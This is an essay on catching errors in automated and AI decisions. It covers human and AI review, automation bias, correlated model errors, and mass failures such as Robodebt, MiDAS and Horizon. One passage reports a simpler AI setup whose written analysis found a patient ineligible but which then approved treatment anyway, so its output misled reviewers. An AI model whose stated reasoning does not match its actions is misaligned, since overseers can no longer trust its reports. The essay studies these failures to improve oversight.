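NaviHealth's tool nH Predict estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing her with similar past patients. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). His estate and other patients sued in 2023.

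They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of doctors to decide coverage and threatened to fire employees who departed from the tool's criteria. UnitedHealth disputes this. A spokesperson said in 2023 that the tool is a guide to what care a patient may need and "is not used to make coverage determinations", as quoted by Wisconsin Law Journal (2025).

Patients must normally complete all four levels of Medicare appeals before they can sue. None of these patients had, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025) let them sue, partly because of two further allegations. The patients say that UnitedHealth promptly issues a new refusal whenever someone wins an appeal, and that it pays the few people who get near the last level so that no case reaches a court. If that is true, the formula overstates what appeals achieve, because some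 of the corrections it counts last only until the next refusal.

The judge had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true. He also found that later payment could not repair the harm, because patients who couldn't pay for care themselves had gone without it, and some had allegedly got worse or died.

The claim that the tool has a "90 percent error rate", which has spread on social media, comes from the complaint. The figure is the alleged share of appealed refusals that UnitedHealth reversed, so it doesn't show what share of all refusals were wrong. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, explains this and notes that the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. The inspector general's appeal rate is far higher, at 18 percent, but it covers only requests for admission, while some of the patients in the lawsuit lost coverage partway through their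 care.

Better evidence may come from UnitedHealth's own files. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on how it designed and used nH Predict, but not the source code. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This finding does not isolate the tool's effect, because UnitedHealth began using the contractor and the software at the same time. The case had not gone to trial by September 2026, when the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) gave the patients until October 14 to name their experts.

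### An extra check on veterans' claims

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals from veterans whose claims for disability and other benefits have failed. For almost fifteen years it randomly chose 5 percent of its judges' draft decisions for an additional check by a team of lawyers. When the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before the decision went out.

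*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) compared checked and unchecked decisions using records of nearly 600,000 cases. Because decisions were chosen at random for checking, any later difference between the two groups should be due to the check. The check had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed to the next court or how often that court reversed the decision.

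Ho and colleagues blame the program's design. The board also used the check to measure its own accuracy, so every error the lawyers reported made the board look worse. On paper, the check added a layer of protection, but it seems to have caught few of the errors that mattered to the next court. An agency that uses one team both to find AI errors and to report a low error rate would create the same conflict.

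### Death sentences

Capital cases get the most thorough review in American law. Nearly every death sentence goes to at least one appeals court, so the choice of which cases to appeal cannot explain much of the reversal rate.

Liebman, Fagan and West (2000), in *A Broken System*, studied death sentences imposed between 1973 and 1995. State courts overturned 47 percent because of serious error. Federal courts then overturned 40 percent of the cases that reached them. If the federal rate applied to everything the state courts upheld, 0.53 × 0.60 ≈ 32 percent of the sentences would survive both reviews, which gives the study's error rate of 68 percent.

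"Serious error" in the study means one that led a court to overturn the conviction or the sentence. It does not mean that 68 percent of the prisoners were innocent. In *Capital Appeals Revisited*, Latzer and Cauthen (2000) objected that roughly three in five capital reversals affected only the sentence, not the finding of guilt. Liebman and his colleagues also followed defendants whose cases were reversed by state courts in the round of review after the direct appeal. Of those defendants, 82 percent avoided a new death sentence, including 7 percent who were found not guilty of the capital crime. This suggests that the first decisions were often bad and that review was catching real problems.

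Several layers of court review have not caught every wrongful conviction in death penalty cases. *Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) estimates that at least 4.1 percent of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent. Of the 7,482 people sentenced between 1973 and 2004, 117, or 1.6 percent, had been exonerated by the end of that period. But exoneration takes many years, and most prisoners leave death row before then, usually because a court reduces their sentence to life in prison. Lawyers and courts then give their cases much less attention.

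Gross and colleagues therefore used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early. They estimated what share of prisoners would be exonerated if everyone stayed under threat of execution for 21 years. The 95 percent interval for that share is 2.8 to 5.2 percent. They consider the estimate conservative because some innocent prisoners would not be cleared even in 21 years, though it also depends on the assumption that very few of the people exonerated were guilty.

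If 4.1 percent of the 7,482 were innocent, that is about 307 people, and roughly 190 of them had not been exonerated by the end of 2004. So several layers of expensive review had cleared fewer than four in ten. Some of the reversals that Liebman and his colleagues counted may have made exoneration less likely, because an innocent prisoner who wins a life sentence on appeal loses much of the attention that could have led to proof of his innocence.

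### Ten times the decisions, the same reviewers

Review also takes time, and the number of reviewers does not grow automatically with the number of decisions. The agency with 100,000 decisions received 2,500 appeals a year, 600 against wrong decisions and 1,900 against correct ones. Suppose its reviewers can handle exactly that many appeals.

The agency then uses AI to make a million decisions a year at the same 5 percent error rate. It makes 50,000 wrong decisions and receives 25,000 appeals. If the reviewers work at their old pace and pick appeals at random, they still correct only about 480 wrong decisions. Not counting the errors they add, the residual error rate rises from 4.52 to 4.95 percent, so review now has almost no effect on the error rate. If they instead take every appeal in turn, 22,500 are still waiting after the first year, which is nine years of work.

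They could also spend a tenth as long on each appeal. Suppose they then correct 30 percent of the wrong decisions they see instead of 80, and overturn 10 percent of the correct ones instead of 5. They would fix 1,800 errors and create 1,900, so the agency would make 100 fewer errors if it heard no appeals.

A more accurate AI system would help the people it decides about, but it would not eliminate the backlog of appeals. Even if it made a million decisions a year without a mistake, appeals against 2 percent of them would total 20,000, eight times what the reviewers can handle. AI may also make appeals cheaper, since a chatbot can draft a letter in a minute. That would help wronged people who can't afford a lawyer, but the cost could fall below Shavell's *Rn*, giving people with weak cases a reason to appeal too.

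The agency could hire more reviewers with the money it saves on first decisions, or have a second AI model review the appeals. The second model would clear the queue, but it might miss the same errors as the first. At a correlation of 0.5, it would catch only 40 percent of the errors the first model missed when checking its own work, even if it caught 80 percent of ordinary errors in tests.

Reviewers who can't hear every appeal have to choose among them, as the U.S. Supreme Court does. Shavell warns that this saves money but weakens the threat of review that keeps first decision-makers careful. Reviewers can still give priority to the most urgent and serious appeals. A patient who will lose her nursing care next week should go ahead of someone with a $200 claim.

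## How well people and AI systems check AI output

Omissions are harder to check for than errors in what the AI wrote, such as fake citations. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, explains that nothing in a legal brief shows that a controlling precedent is missing, so a lawyer can find the omission only by redoing the research the AI tool was supposed to do.

Williams, who works at a New York appeals court, studied the state's rules on AI in court filings. A model rule that judges there may adopt requires lawyers to "carefully review" what AI helped them write and make sure it contains no fictitious cases. A lawyer could look up every citation, truthfully certify her review, and still lose because of a case that neither she nor the software found.

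AI checkers also have trouble detecting omissions. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI models and two commercial review tools look for them. His first set was too easy, so he made it harder, partly by deleting text instead of altering it. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence.

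### People who check AI suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, but it also matters to governments, which often promise that a human will check their software's recommendations. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies. He argued that people mostly cannot do the checking these policies require, and that promising oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before relying on it.

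Officials can also override software for bad reasons. In a 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, the economist Alex Albright found that judges overrode the lenient recommendation that came with a moderate risk score more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

Later experiments have measured how much wrong advice misleads people. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. These figures do not show how well the radiologists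 would have done without suggestions.

Training does not seem to solve the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT if they wanted. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for one group. The other group got error-free suggestions, according to the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The group given errors had diagnostic scores 14 percentage points lower, according to KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a seminar announcement that wrongly describes the other group as unassisted. Only about 70 percent of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. If the errors harmed only those who did, their scores fell by about 20 points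 on average.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals working with and without AI advice. Correct advice helped them greatly, but wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

Some errors of commission are much easier to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures, supposedly extracted by AI, against tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Participants corrected 82 percent of the mistyped figures and about 77 percent of those taken from the wrong year or category. But they corrected only 31 percent of the figures that broke the written rules on which emissions count, even though those rules were at the bottom of every screen. The misread statute in *H.C. v. Contreras* was this harder kind of error.

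People also reject good advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to tell lies from truth with help from a model that was right 90 percent of the time. They overrode it so often that their own accuracy was 76 percent. People are known to be poor at detecting lies, so officials who know their field may do better.

Experts also object to some correct output. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos. Experts caught 44 percent of the errors that researchers had planted in its output, and objected to 10 percent of the correct output. If experts checked 1,000 findings at these rates, and 50 of the findings were wrong, they would catch 22 errors and object to 95 correct findings. Reversing every finding they objected to would raise the number of errors from 50 to 123. Institutions should therefore examine a disputed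 finding more closely before deciding whether to reverse it.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial in real clinics, found no statistically detectable difference between the notes of physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment and the notes of those who had not. The physicians evidently did not copy the assessment wholesale, but this result does not show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

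### When people and AI do better together

The best evidence that AI can improve checking comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. It randomly assigned 105,915 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI support. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 percent for standard screening. The rest were interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings.

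Out of every 1,000 women with cancer, AI-supported screening would find about 67 more than screening without AI. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that 98.5 percent of healthy women got a correct all-clear both with and without AI, so AI did not increase false alarms. Radiologists also had 44 percent fewer readings with AI. Interval cancers were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

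The software first scored each mammogram for risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist then read the low-risk and intermediate-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI's findings to help them. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of scans went to a single reader.

The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment did badly with AI suggestions and the Swedish radiologists did well, but the two results are compatible. In Dratsch's experiment, 30 percent of the suggestions after the first ten were wrong. If a system is wrong much less often, automation bias does little harm, and the system's correct suggestions can outweigh that harm. Mistakes in screening are also easier to discover than mistakes in courts and welfare offices, because many missed cancers eventually cause symptoms,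 while a wrongly denied benefits claim produces no similar sign that the agency made a mistake.

The closest legal equivalent concerns default judgments, in which a court rules for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded. In debt cases, this can lead to the seizure of part of the defendant's wages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 debt cases in which a Los Angeles court had granted such a judgment. Four percent had a major defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as the plaintiff having sued too late. In another 10 percent, the court should have awarded less. Staff have an average of four minutes to check a file of about 55 pages against more than a dozen requirements.

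Worledge and colleagues then had 66 law students review cases from the same court. Half of the reviews used an AI assistant that recommended whether each requirement was met and linked to the supporting passage in the file. With the assistant, students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time. The biggest gain was on the amount of the debt, where they made 62 percent fewer errors.

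Some plaintiffs had requested more money than their original complaint allowed. Students with AI caught this in 17 of 18 reviews, and students without it in 11 of 18. But both groups missed half of the six cases in which the plaintiff had not properly proved who owned the debt. Students with AI sometimes accepted wrong recommendations where unaided students got the answer right, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes. They also did better than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, though only by a point or two on most.

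### AI as the checker

An institution could also use a second AI system to check the first. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AR-BENCH* by altering real Chinese criminal judgments to introduce a wrong or missing charge, an unlawful or unsuitable prison term, or an unlawful fine. Fourteen models had to detect whether a judgment contained an error, classify the error, and correct it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models.

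| Model | Detection | Classification | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 92 | 94 | 73 |
| Qwen3-Max | 92 | 95 | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 88 | 92 | 73 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86 | 89 | 51 |
| GPT-4o | 81 | 90 | 62 |
| Farui-Plus (legal model) | 48 | 66 | 53 |
| LawLLM-7B (legal model) | 26 | 40 | 31 |

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher, but the gap between detection and correction may persist. GPT-5.1 corrected only about half of the errors, even though the correction task specified the type of error. An agency could reasonably use such a model to pick out decisions for a human to reconsider, but not to rewrite them. Omissions were again a weak point, since the models were good at replacing a wrong charge but struggled to supply a missing one.

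Li and colleagues conclude from 150 of the judgments that people are substantially better than the models. People clearly outscored Qwen3-Max on correction, by 70 to 54, but on detection they scored 49.5 out of 100 and the model 48.5. Both probably did much better at detection than these scores suggest. If nearly every judgment in the sample contained an error, the measure that Li and colleagues used cannot go much above 50. In that case, people and the model both found almost all of the errors, and the sample cannot show how often either would have objected to a correct judgment.

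An AI system that cannot correct its own mistakes may still be able to flag decisions that might be wrong. In *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, Seck (2026) compares two simple ways of prompting a model with a system he built to challenge its own conclusions and hold doubtful ones for human review. Across 11 appeals against insurers' refusals to approve treatment, Seck reports no silent errors (errors that take effect without being flagged for review) for his system, and five and six for the other two.

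The evidence is limited. Seck's summary lists 10 correct decisions for his system and 6 and 5 for the others, but his case-by-case results add up to 9, 5 and 4. Those totals would mean 6 and 7 silent errors for the others. The case-by-case results also show that his system held 7 of the 11 cases for a person. If it had picked 7 at random, it would have had a 38 percent chance of catching both of its errors. Seck chose the cases to expose the failures his system was meant to prevent, and he acknowledges that 11 cases are too few for statistical confidence in the accuracy figures.

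In one failure he describes, a simpler setup wrote a long analysis that correctly found that a patient did not meet the insurer's criteria, and then approved the treatment anyway. A reviewer who read only the analysis would have thought the system had got the case right.

Asking a model how sure it is does not reliably identify its errors either. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) gave three AI tools 60 problems in Indian contract law and asked them to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Meta AI gave a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 9 on 31.7 percent of the problems, Perplexity on 15 percent and ChatGPT on 6.7 percent. An agency that sent only low-confidence answers to a human would have missed all of these errors.

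### Models that make the same mistakes

Researchers have also measured how much models' mistakes overlap; the greater the overlap, the less a second model can add as a checker. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Mistakes overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies. Replacing a checker with a more accurate model could therefore make its mistakes more like those of the system it checks.

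Shared errors also distort measurements of accuracy. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models weaker than itself because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the same company as the grader. An agency that uses one AI system to measure another's error rate may therefore underestimate that rate.

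Adding more models protects less than it would if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges provided about as much information as two independent judges would have. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.39, close to the 0.5 in the earlier example of two checkers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher average correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of three models, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

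How often all models fail on the same problem depends on the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that every model got the same 5.2 percent of problems wrong in a mathematics test, but that each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one model. An agency would have to measure how often its models fail together on its own cases.

Litvak's experiment seems to show the opposite because he counted a planted error as caught if any system reported it. Counted this way, combining all the systems' findings raised the number caught from 71 to 93, but a majority vote would discard any error that only one system reported. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5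 percent.

Keeping every objection also creates more reading. The 11 systems in Litvak's results made 3,641 comments on ten papers, or about 364 per paper, and someone would have to read them all to benefit from the 93 catches. Many of the comments must have been duplicates or about genuine flaws in the originals, and he did not measure how many were wrong.

### What improves checking

One way to limit automation bias is to have the checker reach a judgment before seeing the AI's answer. ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish screening study, used AI as a third reader whose results the two radiologists could not see. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had been concerned. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this worked better than two radiologists alone. The study does not show how much hiding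 the results contributed, because adding a third reader could by itself explain the gain.

Forming a view before seeing the AI's output can also make people stubborn. The experts in *EduPanel* changed their ratings in only 21 percent of instances where the AI was wrong and 17 percent where it was right. They rejected most of the AI's mistakes, but they also ignored most of its good advice. An independent judgment also takes as long as doing the work without AI. That would defeat the purpose of using AI for a parking fine, but it may be worth the time before a deportation, especially because it is the only dependable way to find what the AI left out.

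Institutions can test their checkers by planting errors in the material they review. Axon's software for drafting police reports can insert nonsense sentences that an officer has to remove. In *The AI Trapdoor Lying in Wait for Workers*, Stanley (2025) doubts that this safeguard is useful and writes that police departments often leave such features off. A nonsense sentence tests only whether the officer read the page. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment were good at spotting typing errors but bad at spotting broken rules, so a test with obvious errors would have made them look far better than they were.

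Errors planted to test reviewers should resemble the ones the AI system makes, including missing documents. So far, planted errors have mainly been used to measure how well reviewers check AI output, and it is not yet known whether regular tests also make people more careful. The institution must remove every planted error before a decision takes effect.

Giving people more time to check helps, though the evidence is not clear-cut. Worledge and colleagues audited 92 randomly chosen requests for default judgment for certain grounds for rejection. Six had major defects, but the Los Angeles court had rejected none of the 92 on those grounds. Law students without AI caught about 73 percent of such defects when they had up to ten minutes a case. They also had an explicit checklist, which court staff did not, so time may explain only part of the difference. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the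 time people took had almost no correlation with their accuracy before adjusting for age, attitudes and other factors. After adjustment, people who took longer were more accurate, but they also objected to more correct figures.

The effort needed to reject AI output also affects how people check it. When Beck and colleagues required people to type in a correction for each figure they rejected, people rejected fewer figures, whether wrong or right. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. An agency that makes officials write a long justification for departing from the AI's recommendation, but not for accepting it, gives them an incentive to agree because agreeing takes less time.

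Checkers also do better when they can compare a claim directly with its source. The assistant that Worledge and colleagues built had to find quotations before writing its recommendation, and ordinary software discarded any quotation that did not appear in the file. This made invented evidence very unlikely and let students verify an answer faster than they could have found it themselves. The four requirements with the biggest time savings all involved searching many pages for a particular fact.

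An AI system's explanations of its own reasoning do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Giving an AI checker the source text does not necessarily improve its accuracy either. In *AR-BENCH*, Qwen3-Max's detection accuracy fell from 97 to 96 percent when it received the relevant statutes along with a correct analysis of the case.

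Choosing checkers that differ from the system they check can also improve checking. A model from another company may help, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that it may not be different enough. A system with a mediocre overall score can still be a useful second checker. In Litvak's experiment, the commercial tool Refine.ink caught only 57 errors, and five of the general models caught more, but it found more of the errors that the best model had missed than any other system did. It also cost about $50 a paper, compared with 30 cents for the best model.

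In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were more skeptical of AI missed fewer of its errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more of the correct figures. The employees most enthusiastic about an agency's new AI system are therefore probably the wrong people to review its output.

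## When one fault is repeated across thousands of decisions

Even a skeptical reviewer may not notice that an error in one file is repeated in thousands of others. Such an error can persist despite case-by-case review, even if every reviewer applies the law correctly.

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a software fault caused any one refusal of benefits. Under the illustrative limits used for the robbery trial, the fault would be harmless under all five American tests, since even *Chapman* would tolerate 5 percent. But if the fault was present in 40,000 refusals, about 800 people were wrongly refused benefits. A court that judged each case separately could correctly find every time that the fault probably made no difference, and all 800 errors would remain uncorrected.

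The burden of proof adds to the problem. In *Shinseki v. Sanders* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a person who challenges an agency's decision normally has to show that the agency's error harmed them. Woodrow Sanders, a veteran, blamed a wartime bazooka explosion for the loss of sight in one eye. The Department of Veterans Affairs had not properly told him which evidence he needed to supply and which the department would seek. A lower court had presumed that such failures were harmful unless the department proved otherwise, but the Supreme Court rejected that presumption.

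That is reasonable when the claimant knows best what he would have done differently. It works badly for a software fault, because the claimant has only his own file and the agency has all of them. But the Court also accepted that the specialist court for veterans' appeals could learn from many cases which kinds of error usually do harm. If a test on a sample of files showed that a fault often changes the result, judges could use that finding in every case the fault affected.

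### Robodebt in Australia

From 2015, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The scheme often spread the annual figure evenly across the year and treated the result as the person's actual fortnightly income. This method, called income averaging, relied on the false assumption that people on benefits had stable earnings, as The Conversation explains.

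Say a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. Averaging her income over the year gives her A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 during the 13 fortnights when she earned nothing. To clear herself, she has to find payslips that might be several years old.

The Australian government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, according to *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 Senate committee report. The committee called for a royal commission, a powerful form of public inquiry.

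Some people challenged their debts and won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points to numerous rulings against averaging at the first level of the country's administrative tribunal. Each ruling helped one person, but other recipients could not easily learn that the tribunal kept rejecting the method, because it did not publish decisions at that level and the department did not appeal them to the level where decisions were published.

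The *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports that the scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government did not stop relying solely on averaging until November 2019. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that month. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and reached a settlement that The New Daily (2023) puts at A$1.2 billion. In 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

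### MiDAS in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began letting a computer system called MiDAS decide who had committed fraud. When records did not match, the system sent the claimant questions, often to an online account she no longer checked. If she did not answer in time, it could find her guilty of fraud, order her to repay the benefits and add a penalty of up to four times the amount. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked these conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*.

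By August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency had used MiDAS to accuse 49,910 people of fraud in 62,784 cases. The agency eventually rechecked all of them and reversed 85 percent of the accusations, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). The better-known figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier review and covers findings that no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*.

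There had been a similar warning in the appeals. A state auditor found that only 8 percent of the appealed fraud findings held up. These cases turned out to be a fairly good guide to the rest, though appealed cases normally are not. The auditor also found that the agency had given people inadequate notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). A court that strictly applied its deadlines would have penalized these people for a delay the agency had caused.

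A 2017 settlement required the agency to give better notice and recheck the computer's findings. Victims sued for compensation in 2015, but the state did not agree to pay $20 million until 2022, and a judge did not approve the payment until January 2024. According to a news story in the AI Incident Database, the lawyers' list of eligible people had only about 8,100 names. The 2022 settlement covered only people whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after March 9, 2015, six months before the lawsuit, because Michigan law allowed only six months to give notice of such claims. The payment averages about $2,500 per person before legal fees.

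### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax authority pays an allowance that covers part of parents' childcare costs. For years, it could demand back a full year's allowance, often more than €10,000, if a parent had failed to pay a small part of her own contribution or could not prove that she had paid it. It also wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters and refused them ordinary repayment plans.

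From 2013 the authority used a risk model to help choose whom to investigate. The model learned from past cases, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores but, according to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, were not told why an application had scored so high.

Unlike many Australians who challenged their debts, Dutch parents often lost in court. The country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could demand a proportionate amount. Before then, judges would uphold a demand if the authority had followed the rule, so case-by-case review helped to entrench the fault. The court later admitted that it had stuck to the harsh rule for too long.

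In 2017 the national ombudsman criticized the treatment of 232 families. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. It promised €30,000 to each parent it recognized as a victim, and more to those with larger losses. Tens of thousands of parents have qualified, but working out the larger claims has taken years.

### Horizon in Britain

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the computer company Fujitsu, in its branches. Bugs sometimes made it show shortfalls that did not exist. Some Fujitsu employees knew this before the rollout, according to the public inquiry's report, Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025).

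Under their contracts, the postmasters who ran the branches had to cover the imaginary losses. From 2000 to 2013 the Post Office also prosecuted many of them in England and Wales, using Horizon's figures as evidence that money had disappeared and that theft or fraud was the only explanation. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Postmasters could rarely produce such evidence because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of the bugs.

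Postmasters complained about Horizon almost as soon as it arrived, but the Post Office insisted that the system was reliable and told many of them that nobody else had reported problems. About 555 of them sued together, and in 2019, twenty years after the rollout, a High Court judge accepted their main arguments about the system. The inquiry found that many hundreds of people had been wrongly convicted and many thousands held liable for losses that never happened. By July 2026 more than 13,300 people had received about £1.67 billion, according to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026).

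| System | Fault | Scale | When the fault operated | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Spread annual income evenly over the year | About 433,000 people | 2015–2019 | All averaged debts cut to zero |
| MiDAS | Automatic findings of fraud | 49,910 people | 2013–2015 | Every case rechecked; $20 million for some victims |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Full repayment for small mistakes; biased selection | Tens of thousands of families | Mid-2000s to 2019 | Lump sum, with more for larger losses |
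| Horizon | False shortfalls in accounts | Over 13,300 people compensated so far | From 1999 | Hundreds of convictions quashed by statute |

### What carries over to AI

Most of these systems were not AI in the modern sense. Robodebt relied on simple division, MiDAS applied programmed rules, and Horizon was faulty accounting software. Only the Dutch risk model learned from data, and the repayment rule probably caused more of the harm than the model did.

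The institutional failures don't depend on the technology. In all four cases the authority presumed its own output was correct and left each person to disprove it. An agency could do the same with a language model, and the model's fluent explanations might make its decisions harder to challenge than a bare number would.

Finding everyone affected by an error would be more difficult with AI. Once someone understood income averaging, officials could identify the averaged debts from their records. A language model might overlook handwritten letters in three files out of ten, with no obvious pattern, and stop doing so after an update. The agency would need to know which model version handled each claim, then rerun or recheck every claim that contained a handwritten letter.

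In June 2025, ProPublica reported on an AI tool that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had used to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The tool gave a language model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It also recorded more than a thousand contracts as worth $34 million each, although some were worth only tens of thousands of dollars. It flagged about 2,000 contracts in total. Veterans Affairs had already cancelled at least two dozen of those, though not necessarily because of the tool.

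Someone who read only one of these results might have blamed the wrong value on a typing error, but when a thousand contracts all have the same value of $34 million, the system is obviously at fault. Institutions can easily look for such patterns if one person sees all the results, which no appeal judge does.

### Reopening, voiding or repairing

The main advantage of reopening each case is that it preserves correct decisions. In Michigan's recheck, the agency let about 15 percent of the fraud findings stand. But the recheck finished two years after the automatic findings stopped, and people whose wages the state had taken in 2014 had to wait for the agency to reach their cases.

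Reopening a decision also requires records of the evidence behind it. Hansard's *Post Office Legislation* (2024) records that the British courts had quashed only about 100 Horizon convictions in three years when the minister Kevin Hollinrake presented a bill to quash the rest. He said that in many cases the evidence had long been lost, or the postmasters no longer trusted the courts enough to come forward. In a Cambridge talk, *Can the 'Post Office convictions' be quashed by legislation?*, the legal scholar Jonathan Rogers explained why lost evidence is a problem. Even if prosecutors don't oppose an appeal, the judges must decide for themselves that the conviction is unsafe, and they can't do that if nobody knows what the evidence was.

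The UK Parliament's *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024* instead quashed, as a class, all convictions that met certain conditions on May 24, 2024. The alleged offense had to be of a listed type, such as theft or false accounting, and date from September 1996 to the end of 2018. The person had to have been working in a post office business that was using Horizon, and the alleged offense had to be connected with that work. Nobody had to show that Horizon's figures had contributed to the conviction.

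The law therefore probably cleared some guilty people. Hollinrake called this "a price worth paying" to exonerate the innocent. To limit the harm, the government required anyone seeking compensation to sign a statement that they had not committed the crime (government announcement, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2024).

A piece in Prospect argued that Parliament should not decide whether individuals are guilty. It proposed that the Post Office routinely support referrals to the appeal court, which could reject any without merit, and that victims receive compensation without waiting for the court. But this offers little to someone whose records no longer exist, and the courts were slow. By late 2025 officials had found 611 people with convictions that the Act quashed, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Victims and Tackling Violence Against Women* (2026). At the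 rate of 100 every three years, the courts would have needed about 18 years to clear them.

Voiding a class of decisions also leaves a lot of case-by-case work. The Ministry of Justice's *Quashed convictions management information* (2025) reports that officials had to compare records from the police, the courts, the tax authority and the Post Office to find out whose convictions the Act had quashed, and that inconsistencies between the records slowed them down.

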